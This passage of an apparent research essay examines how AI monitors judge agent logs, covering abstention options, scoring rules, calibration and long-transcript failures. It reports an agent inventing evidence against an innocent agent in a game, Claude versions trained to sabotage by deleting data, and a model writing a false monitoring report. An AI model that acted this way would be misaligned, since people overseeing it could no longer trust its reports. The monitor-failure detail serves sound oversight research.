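A monitor can invent evidence even when the format doesn't demand it. In the AI Village, a project in which agents built on different companies' models work together, twelve agents spent several days developing a role-playing game. Every morning each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game unnoticed. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote a suspect out. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes what happened to GPT-5.

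Technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the other agents suspicious. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. DeepSeek went through a script GPT-5 had written and claimed to find the word EGG in the pattern of the white space. The other agents accepted this, and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 apologized, though it had not been a saboteur on any day.

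The game didn't require anyone to make an accusation, so a forced choice can't explain this one. The rules did give the agents a reason to look for saboteurs, because the agents knew there were likely to be some. But with a six-sided die, each agent had only a one in six chance of being a saboteur on a given day, and about one day in nine would have had none. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have started with a suspect and, in Tekofsky's words, "brute forced" a reason by searching until something turned up.

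A search like that usually finds something because, as with the 14 claims in VerifyMAS, every attempt is another chance of a false hit. If each way of reading the white space had a 1% chance of spelling EGG by accident, trying a hundred ways would give a 63% chance of at least one hit. An accuser who reports only the hit leaves out how many ways they tried, which is the number that matters most for judging it. The same goes for a monitor that searches a long transcript for something to quote.

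This is a single incident in a game that rewarded suspicion, so we can't infer much from it about how often monitors invent evidence. It does show that allowing abstention would not be enough to stop them, since every agent in the Village was free to say nothing.

### How a written reason persuades

The unanimous vote also raises the worry that a bad reason can persuade whoever reads it next. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much written arguments sway people and models on everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to the radio in private. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each of 200 answers and another against it. The arguments added no facts about the situation and only pointed to circumstances that might hold. The argument against "bedroom", for instance, was that people often share one. People gave 3,000 ratings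 of the answers' plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 17 models gave another 13,600.

Arguing against a correct answer is the closest equivalent here to accusing an innocent agent. Such arguments lowered people's average rating by 1.4 points on one set of questions and 1.1 on the other. Ratings from OpenAI's models fell by 1.7 points on both sets, and those from the other models fell by 1.1 and 1.2. Longer arguments were hardly more persuasive than short ones.

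Arguments for wrong answers also raised ratings, though by less. People's ratings rose by about half a point and the models' by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

When Palta and colleagues showed arguments for and against an answer together, ratings of correct answers fell less, by about 0.7 points among people and 0.3 to 0.6 among models. This suggests giving reviewers the best innocent explanation alongside the monitor's accusation. But doing so would also help guilty agents. An argument against a wrong answer lowered people's ratings by about half a point, and most of that drop disappeared when they also saw an argument for the answer.

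The raters in this study could rely only on common sense, while a reviewer can open the transcript and should then be harder to mislead. But a reviewer with hundreds of flags to clear may not open it, and a second model that reads the first monitor's report may not have the transcript.

Psychologists have found a related effect in witnesses. In *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation* (1998), Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and college students a film clip, then made them answer questions about things that had not happened in it. A week later, some participants in every age group remembered their made-up answers as things they had seen, children more often than college students. Zaragoza and colleagues reported in *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001) that false memories were more common when the interviewer had told the witness that an invented answer was correct. If a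 monitor's report goes into a case file, later monitors can similarly take an invented detail as fact, even though a monitor that reads one log and stops has no memory to distort.

### When checking the quotation helps

Defenders of the evidence format argue that a quotation gives a reviewer something to look up, unlike a bare "yes". They are right about invented facts, because a program can instantly search the log for the quoted words and reject any flag whose quotation isn't there. If the program also compares the name and the time, it will catch a real sentence that the monitor has attributed to the wrong agent.

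The search doesn't catch a monitor that reads too much into real evidence. Agent C did write that the test was "blocking everything", so that quotation would pass, and so would the white space in GPT-5's script. The search also can't reveal what the monitor left out, such as agent E's edit to the same file that morning.

A stricter kind of citation may do better. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model judge look for errors in answers that another model had written from source documents. When they numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors the judge found fell by only half a percentage point.

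This is the opposite of what happened on AutoMonitor-Bench, and the difference may be due to what the judge has to cite. Monitors on AutoMonitor-Bench quote the suspect's own words, so they always have something to quote. The judge in this experiment had to tie each complaint to a separate document, which may contain nothing to cite for an unfounded complaint. The evidence is weak because the test used only 166 answers and changed the numbering and the citation rule at the same time.

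The judge also needs the correct source. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave it the source for a different question, and it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the correct one.

For the refund log, the stricter rule would require the monitor to cite both the team rule that an agent broke and the log entry that shows the breach. The monitor could easily cite the rule on switching off tests, but no entry shows that the ticket is missing, so the lack of evidence would be obvious.

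Testing the accusation itself is better still. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the rejected program and the reviewer's corrected version. If the two behave identically, or the correction fails where the original works, the filter overturns the rejection. In Farrag's replication, it overturned 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct programs. Many of the others turned out to have real defects, and among the 58 rejections of programs with no confirmed defect, the filter overturned 30. It also cleared 11 buggy programs that the reviewers had caught.

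Few claims about misconduct can be checked by running a program. For the disabled test, the closest check is to look for the ticket. Even if there is no ticket, C's complaint doesn't show that C was the one who broke the rule.

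## Adding "nobody" and "cannot tell" to the allowed answers

A monitor reading the refund log can answer "nobody" or "cannot tell" only if its answer format allows those answers. Developers can add a sentence to the prompt, such as "If you cannot determine the answer from the log, answer 'cannot tell'". They can also add a value to the answer schema, the list of fields and permitted values that the software accepts. If the software enforces a schema that lists only the names A to E, the monitor will return a name even when the prompt allows "cannot tell".

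### Why a single "none" loses information

Some formats use the same answer for "nobody" and "cannot tell". An empty list from VerifyMAS can mean that the run was clean or that the model couldn't tell who made the mistake, and an empty vote in POIROT is just as ambiguous. The evidence prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench tells the monitor to answer "false" when the evidence is insufficient, so "false" can mean either good conduct or a lack of proof.

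This matters when people decide which cases to look at again. The monitor in the earlier table left 865 of 1,000 logs unflagged, and 10 of those were guilty. Suppose that with two separate options it would have divided them like this:

| Answer | Logs | Guilty logs | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
| "Cannot tell" | 65 | 8 | 12% |
| Merged "none" | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |

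A reviewer with time for 65 logs would read the "cannot tell" pile and find eight guilty ones. A random draw of 65 logs from the merged pile would include fewer than one guilty log on average. The split is invented, and a real monitor's "cannot tell" answers might be less concentrated on the guilty logs.

Recognising that no answer fits and recognising that the evidence is too thin may also be different skills. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored them separately in *Instruction Boundary*, using models that are now old. When the given facts left a statement undecided, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "Unknown" 52% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 67%. When a multiple-choice question had no correct option, Claude noticed only 7% of the time and Gemini 18%. The two sets of questions differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap, but a combined score would have hidden it.

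### Asking what would settle the case

A better schema for the refund log could look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misconduct | Log entries, and the rule they break | The 14:40 change switched off the refund test |
| Evidence against it | Log entries or rules, or "none found" | The rules allow this for a test that fails at random, with a ticket |
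| Did misconduct occur? | Yes, no, cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Who was responsible? | A to E, nobody, cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| What record would settle it? | A named record, or "none known" | The ticket system, and the login records of the shared account |

The schema has separate fields for detection and attribution because a monitor may be confident about one and not the other. The evidence comes before the verdicts because a monitor that gives its verdicts first will tend to quote whatever supports them. The schema requires evidence on both sides because requiring only incriminating quotations can make a monitor accuse more readily.

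The last field, which names the missing record, gives people something to act on when the monitor abstains. It also exposes careless abstentions, because a monitor that names a record it already has probably didn't read it. If the same missing record comes up repeatedly, the developers know what to give the monitor next. Each field addresses a known problem, but this is an argument about design and doesn't prove that the fields work well together.

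### Why models guess

Models often guess even when they could abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace this partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A model that guesses September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while one that says "I don't know" has no chance.

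Developers use such scores to choose between models and tune them. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most some credit. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

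A few tests do reward abstention. One bias benchmark describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "I don't know". This question is similar to "which agent is responsible?" However, Kalai and colleagues point out that the benchmark is part of a safety leaderboard, not the main one.

The argument shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under this kind of grading, but not how much of any particular model's guessing comes from being graded this way. Still, a developer who trains a monitor on a benchmark like Who&When, where only the right name earns credit, would be teaching it to guess.

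### A stated price for a wrong accusation

The proposed remedy is to announce the price of an error in the question itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, suggests wording for this. The instructions set a confidence target *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then beats abstaining when

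*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong accusation costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so a monitor needs nine correct accusations to make up for each false one.

The choice of target matters in the refund log, where the monitor puts the chance of misconduct at 60% and the chance that C is guilty at 18%.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected score, *t* = 0.5 | Expected score, *t* = 0.9 |
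|---|---|---|---|
| "Agent C did it" | 18% | −0.64 | −7.2 |
| "Somebody did it" | 60% | +0.20 | −3.0 |
| "Nobody did it" | 40% | −0.20 | −5.0 |
| "Cannot tell" | – | 0 | 0 |

At a target of 0.5, the monitor should report misconduct without naming anyone, and at 0.9 it should abstain. The rule penalizes wrongly clearing an agent as heavily as wrongly accusing one, which few teams would want. The right target depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

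Kalai and colleagues tried a version of the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In their version, abstaining earns *t* points and a wrong answer earns nothing, which creates the same incentives. All four models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, every model scored worse than a program that always says "I don't know".

One simple addition was to have the model answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. With a penalty of 1 point per error, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, it lowered both models' scores because it also removed some right answers.

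The trick would be easy to apply to monitors. If a monitor returns "true" on 60% of its attempts at a log, two attempts will disagree 48% of the time, and each disagreement would become a "cannot tell". The trick would not remove errors that a model repeats every time, such as blaming the Fundamentals Analyst.

### When the option itself causes the abstention

A "cannot tell" from a monitor is useful only if it reflects the evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' abstentions often reflect the prompt. The researchers gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed some facts and a conclusion that was definitely true or false, and the model had to say which. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy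 fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano fared worst. On the harder of the two problem sets, it abstained on 69% of the problems and its accuracy dropped from 62% to 23%.

The wording of the option hardly mattered. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked the same way as "Unknown". So did the deliberately irrelevant words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed abstention by at most 6.2 points. Labelling the answers A, B and C changed little, and moving the option to first or second place changed abstention by at most 4.1 points. The type of question mattered far more. When "Unknown" was added to multiple-choice exam questions with four ordinary answers, the same models picked it at most 7.4% of the time. Many monitors answer a yes-or-no question, which is closer to the logic problems than to the exam questions.

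Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the problems and guesses the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, and *k* is 32%. On this simple reckoning, the models knew about a third of the answers and guessed the other two-thirds, so Ling and colleagues read too much into the score when they conclude that the models could have answered all along. A monitor that is right 66% of the time would lose 2.4 points per verdict on average under the 90% target, so it ought to abstain.

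Other details suggest that the abstentions carried some information. The models picked "Unknown" much more often on problems where it was the correct answer. One model chose "Cerulean" and wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The extra option also changes the problem, because without it the prompt implies that every conclusion is provably true or false, and a model that can't prove one answer can give the other.

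The models' explanations for their abstentions were less reliable. When asked whether they had lacked the ability to solve the problem or it had no answer, they answered that it had none in at least 94.6% of cases, and were wrong each time. A monitor that writes "the log does not settle this" may likewise have abstained because of its own limits. This is another reason to require it to name the missing record, so that a person can check whether the record would help.

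In Google's Gemma 4, the only model family where the researchers varied size, the effect shrank as the models got larger and was largely gone in the biggest. A frontier model used as a monitor may show less of it. But abstention also rose with the number of reasoning steps a problem needed, and judging a long agent transcript can take many.

### How well models know when to abstain

The newest results are mixed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the rule with a stated target to 12 versions of four small open models. At a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of factual questions. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have increased it. Changing the target also had little effect on eight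 other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

Training didn't fix this reliably. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to the target. At a target of 0.75, it answered 1% of the questions. When the prompt also contained the line "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%. A production monitor's instructions may be pages long, and any line in them could have a similar effect, so developers need to test abstention with the full prompt they will use.

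These are small models, and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did adjust to the target. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) covers a wider range of eleven models, up to GPT-5.5. The models answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, once with a forced choice and once with permission to abstain. When allowed to abstain, a model listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9.

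| | Forced choice | Answer or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (% of all questions) | 86.9 | 78.6 |
| Wrong answers (% of all questions) | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Abstentions (% of all questions) | 0 | 12.3 |

The number of wrong answers fell for all eleven models, but about 69% of the abstentions replaced an answer that would have been right, and only 31% prevented an error. Abstaining at this rate of error prevention improves the score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 points, which corresponds to a target of roughly 0.69. With a penalty of 9, the models would score −0.31 per question when forced to choose and −0.015 when allowed to abstain, which is a large improvement but still no better than always abstaining.

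Without an explicit "cannot tell" option, readers would have to infer a model's doubt from its tone, which is a poor guide. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. When a question left out what it referred to, models that answered anyway stated the meaning they had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 6% of cases.

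The refund log has this kind of gap, and AbstentionBench tests how models handle such gaps. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the benchmark as combining 20 datasets of questions that can't be answered as posed, many because the context omits something essential. It also includes answerable questions so that a model can't do well by abstaining on everything. In tests on the benchmark, training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, and *PhantomBench* (2026) notes similar results in more recent work. This is a problem for monitoring because the models best able to follow a long transcript are usually reasoning models.

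### When every case looks benign

A monitor with only two answers can also choose "innocent" when it is unsure. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used records of 25 teams playing 25 rounds of trivia. Each team had three people and an AI assistant that was helpful for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them. The monitors saw the conversation, the players' choices and how much they trusted each other, but not the trivia questions. They had to label the assistant's behavior as helpful or malicious.

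With ten rounds to read, OpenAI's o3 was right 82% of the time and GPT-4.1 81%, where guessing would give 50%. With one round, every model without extra training (fine-tuning) called every case benign, so they missed all the malicious ones. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 50 single rounds, it caught every malicious round, with a false alarm rate of 17.8%. If 5% of rounds were malicious, about 23% of its flags would be right.

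Musaffar and colleagues call the original failure a "benign bias" and cautiously link it to models' tendency to be agreeable. A simpler explanation is that a single round without the question gives a monitor very little evidence, so "cannot tell" would have been a fair answer if the format had allowed it. The fine-tuned model's success counts against this, because it found a usable signal in the same material. But the assistant always turned malicious after round ten, so the model may have learned to recognise a late round instead of a malicious assistant. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. Whichever explanation is right, the reports would have misled anyone relying on them, because a monitor that always answers "benign" appears to have checked and found no problems. If it had been able to answer "cannot tell" and had done so every time, users would have seen that it wasn't working.

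### Three saboteurs and two benign models

An auditor who could express doubt did well in a small test at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not teach them to hide it. A researcher had two hours to tell these three from two benign versions, with help from an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test transcripts. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model a probability below 50%, so he classified all five correctly.

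Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor found explicit examples of sabotage by each of the three saboteurs. The test is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because it included only two benign models. A method that wrongly flagged benign models at a rate *f* would clear both with probability (1 − *f*)², which is a quarter even when *f* is 50%. The result also applies only to saboteurs that don't conceal what they do.

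Probabilities let the auditor record suspicion that a yes-or-no verdict would have left out. One of the benign models had written a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. The auditor found no other clear sabotage by it, but in a real audit would have followed up on such warning signs, so a verdict of "not a saboteur" would have closed the case too early.

The automated agent did worse on its own and exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but the overall reports and average scores for the other two models didn't stand out. The benign versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the worst cases harder to notice. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

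### Witnesses at a police lineup

Psychologists have studied both options in eyewitnesses. The police may have arrested the wrong person, so a witness looking at a lineup needs to be able to say that the culprit isn't there, which corresponds to "nobody". In 1981, Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of students and later showed them lineups, some of which didn't include the vandal. When he was missing, 78% of the students whose instructions implied that he was present picked someone anyway, compared with 33% of those told that he might be absent. Research on monitors still lacks an experiment like this, but the result suggests that allowing "nobody" as an answer would prevent many false accusations, though far from all of them.

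Listing "don't know" as an answer has a separate effect. Nathan Weber and Timothy Perfect reported in 2012 that witnesses seldom said "don't know" unprompted but did so much more often when the form listed it, and that identifications by the remaining witnesses were then more reliable.

Wrong guesses are a bigger problem for monitors than for lineup witnesses. Most people in a lineup are stand-ins whom the police know to be innocent, so a witness who guesses will usually pick someone who faces no consequences. Agents A to E are all real suspects, so any of them could face consequences if the monitor guesses wrong.

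## Suspicion scores in place of verdicts

A monitor can score how suspicious each log is instead of deciding whether an agent is guilty. The scores rank the logs from least to most suspicious, and someone else chooses the threshold for flagging a case. A team with little time for reviews can set a high threshold, then lower it after an incident to read more of the logs without running the monitor again.

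A common way to set the threshold is to run the monitor on transcripts known to be innocent and find the score that only a small share of them exceed, say 2%. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains, this keeps the false alarm rate the same however common misconduct is. But it fails if the monitor uses too few different scores. If 15% of innocent transcripts get the highest score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 15% of them. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a method for warning that an agent's run is about to fail, had this problem. When false alarms were capped at 10%, it raised no alert in 25 of 48 experimental runs, because too many successful agents had reached its highest risk level.

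### Three ways to get a number

The easiest method is to ask the monitor for a number. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the output, but models tend to give the same few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. A scale from 0 to 20 made the confidence ratings somewhat more informative for every model.

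The best scale may depend on the task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that model judges agreed most closely with human graders on a 0–5 scale. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges rate the same 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. The 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, but that was still two to three times as many as on a 1–5 scale. When the judges could only accept or reject, answers to a question tied for the top rating 77% to 78% of the time, versus 40% to 47% on the 0–100 scale.

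Small changes to the scale or its description can also change the scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the top mark in 79% of evaluations on a five-point scale, but on a scale ending at 7.2 it usually gave 7.0. When the marks were converted to a range of 100 points, its most common mark was 100 on the ordinary scale and 80 or 90 on two unusual ones. In *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, Chally and Jenish (2026) tested eight monitors and found that removing numerical bands from the scoring instructions improved the ranking on average and made low false alarm rates achievable.

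Another method uses token probabilities, which a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. When the monitor is about to answer "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as its score. This requires no extra runs and produces finely graded scores, but many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. If a monitor reasons before answering, it may have already reached a verdict by the time it writes "yes", so the probability reflects little of its earlier uncertainty.

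Stated probabilities have had smaller errors than token probabilities in some tests and larger ones in others. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's stated probabilities on 490 pairs of answers were off by 12 percentage points on average, and its token probabilities by 27. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the reverse on exam questions in African languages, with errors of 56 points for stated confidence and 43 for token probabilities. The two did about equally well in English. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that such results depend on the prompt, on how researchers combine the token probabilities and on how they estimate the error, so a developer has to test both on the monitor's own task.

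The two can also work together. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) asks the model for a number, then averages all the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. With one open model, this did as well as repeated sampling and used 1.7 times as much compute as an answer alone.

Repeated sampling runs the monitor several times and uses the share of "guilty" verdicts as the score. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one. If the monitor says "guilty" with probability *p*, the share found in *n* runs has a standard error of

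√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the refund log, with *p* = 60% and ten runs, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the score could easily be 50 or 70. A hundred runs would reduce the error to about 5 points.

Averaging stated scores over several runs is a cheaper variant. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage monitor in which one model selects suspicious steps and another scores them. Repeating only the second stage saves money because that stage reads a short extract. At a 5% false alarm rate, using five passes instead of one raised the share of attacks caught from 51% to 60% with Qwen3.6-Flash, from 43% to 49% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 18% to 22% with GPT-4.1-mini.

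### A perfect ranking with wrong probabilities

A score can be good in two separate ways. It ranks well if guilty cases tend to score higher than innocent ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A score is calibrated if it matches how often cases with that score are guilty, so that about 20% of cases scored 20 are guilty.

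Suppose a monitor scores ten logs, two of which contain misconduct. A reliability table groups the logs by score and compares the stated probability in each group with the share of logs that actually contain misconduct.

| Stated probability | Logs | Guilty logs | Actual share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Both guilty logs score higher than every innocent one, so the AUROC is 1. With a threshold of 80, the monitor makes no mistakes. But a reader who treats the scores as percentage probabilities of guilt would expect about six guilty logs instead of two, and a threshold of 50 would produce four false alarms.

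The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. For *N* cases with probabilities *pᵢ* and outcomes *yᵢ* (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent),

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Lower Brier scores are better, and this monitor's is (4 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.7² + 2 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.262. A monitor that gave every log a 20% probability of guilt would get a better score, 0.16, and would be perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the logs are guilty. But it would be useless, because it couldn't distinguish guilty logs from innocent ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about models rating their own answers.

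Another common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between stated and actual percentages, weighted by the number of cases. It is 46 points for the first monitor and zero for the second.

The first monitor is much easier to repair. With enough labelled cases, its developers could learn that scores of 40 and 70 mean "almost certainly innocent" and relabel the scores without changing their order. Relabelling cannot help a monitor that gives every log the same score.

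In practice, too, models can rank well but be poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a security filter's decisions were right. On 13 datasets they had not been trained on, the models ranked the decisions well, but even the best-calibrated model's estimates were off by 21 points on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate models for detecting unsafe text, gave less reliable probabilities than a less conventional model.

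Whether the score needs to be calibrated depends on how people use it. A reviewer who reads the 50 most suspicious logs each week needs only a good ranking. Someone who weighs the harm of a false accusation against the harm of a miss, for example to set a threshold, needs probabilities that match how often the suspicions are correct.

### Long transcripts and rising suspicion

A monitor's scores may also depend on how much it has to read. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, studied this with an agent that reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. They padded transcripts with irrelevant email and file searches to make versions of different lengths, up to more than 50,000 tokens (pieces of words). Then they planted one of four violations near the beginning, middle or end:

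- The agent pays an address that differs from the right one by a single letter.
- It pays the wrong person for a named role, such as the logistics lead.
- It splits a forbidden $9,500 payment into three smaller ones.
- It breaks a restriction on spending, for example by using the dining budget when the user allowed only the resort budget.

Each malicious transcript had a benign twin without the violation. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues measured the suspicion gap, the average score of the malicious transcripts minus that of the benign ones. On transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors tended to score the benign ones as more suspicious than the malicious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was close to zero for the longest group of transcripts.

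They then split the work between two models. The first reads the transcript and fills in a ledger, a short record of the relevant facts, such as who should have received a payment and who did. The second scores only the ledger. In the longest transcripts, this raised Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 points for most of the violations.

The comparison gave the ledger an advantage, however, because Yang and colleagues wrote a separate ledger prompt for each violation. The model looking for a misdirected payment, for example, had instructions to verify the recipient. The standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious, and its prompt stated that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious, which may have led it to excuse some of the planted violations. In a real deployment, nobody knows in advance which check a transcript needs. The results therefore show that a specific question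 works much better than a general one in a long transcript, but not how much of the improvement comes from the ledger itself.

Yang and colleagues also say the method restores calibration, but the suspicion gap doesn't measure calibration. It compares average scores on a five-point scale, and the gap can be wide even when the scores don't match any real frequencies.

### Longer review windows

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* is the original study that found monitors catch more errors but also reject more sound work when they review more actions at once. Han, Yan and Zhang took correct plans for two kinds of agent, one that serves a shop's customers and one that works across several apps. They replaced one action in each plan with an error that the software would accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. Six models reviewed the faulty and correct versions of each plan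 separately, in windows of one, two, three, five or eight actions. The action in question always came last, so only the window size changed.

The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of errors caught and then the percentage of correct plans rejected.

| Monitor and setting | One action | Two actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, shop | 77 / 42 | 80 / 19 | 97 / 94 |
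| Claude Opus 4.8, shop | 99 / 3 | 100 / 19 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shop | 96 / 10 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, apps | 97 / 31 | 100 / 62 | 98 / 70 |

With eight actions, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected every plan in the shop setting, including all 31 correct ones. For all six models, the difference between the two percentages was largest with one or two actions.

Han and colleagues also asked the models for a probability of error from 0 to 100, to see whether a better threshold would fix the problem. It would not in the shop setting, because the ranking got much worse as the window grew. In the apps setting, the ranking barely changed between two and eight actions for five of the six models. Their scores seem to have drifted upwards, and resetting the threshold recovered at most half of what they had lost compared with reviewing one action.

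Much of the problem came from missing evidence. The actions in a window had not run yet, so a monitor given eight actions did not have the results of the first seven. When Han and colleagues supplied those results to Llama-3.3-70B in the shop setting, its rejection rate for correct plans at eight actions fell from 94% to 29%. Adding meaningless text of similar length didn't help. The cause was different in *Paranoid Monitors*, where the evidence was present but buried. A shorter extract can help with that problem, but it can't supply missing results.

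### What a score of 50 means

Suppose two logs both score 50. In the first, two equally credible messages conflict over whether the disabled test was sound or failed at random, so a person has to weigh the evidence. In the second, most of the log is missing, so someone has to find the rest.

Scoring instructions often mix these up. The prompt for Ben-Levi and colleagues' second-stage monitor defines 50 as having "no idea" whether the agent did anything suspicious, but also describes the score as the probability that it behaved inappropriately. Those are different things when misconduct is rare. Evidence changes the odds of guilt according to

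odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence is if the agent is guilty than if it is innocent. With a base rate of 5%, the odds before reading anything are 1 to 19. A monitor with no evidence should therefore say 5. To reach 50, it needs evidence that is 19 times as likely from a guilty agent as from an innocent one.

The second-stage prompt in *Paranoid Monitors* has a similar flaw. It assigns the same score, 3 out of 5, when the ledger has missing data and when the agent's behaviour suggests a hidden second objective. If the first model refuses to process the transcript, the agent automatically gets a 5, so a refusal would count as strong evidence against the agent. Refusals are a real risk, because Claude Haiku 4.5, working as a standard monitor, refused to assess at least 80% of the split-payment transcripts at every length.

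A better format would report the probability of misconduct and, separately, how far a missing record could change it. In the refund case, the monitor puts the probability at 60%. Say there is a 40% chance that a ticket exists, and that misconduct would then be only 5% likely. The two possibilities have to average out to 60%:

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × *q* = 60%,

so *q*, the probability of misconduct if there is no ticket, is about 97%. One look in the ticket system would move the score from 60 to either 5 or 97. If the monitor had already seen every relevant record and still said 60, there would be nothing left to look up, and a person would have to make the judgment.

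No experiment appears to have asked monitors for both numbers. Han and colleagues came closest by adding an option to defer. At eight actions, 18 of 19 deferrals on correct plans cited the need to see a result, which suggests that monitors can often recognise when evidence is missing. The option turned many rejections into deferrals but didn't make the monitors better at telling sound plans from faulty ones, whereas supplying the results did.

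### Telling the monitor about the audit budget

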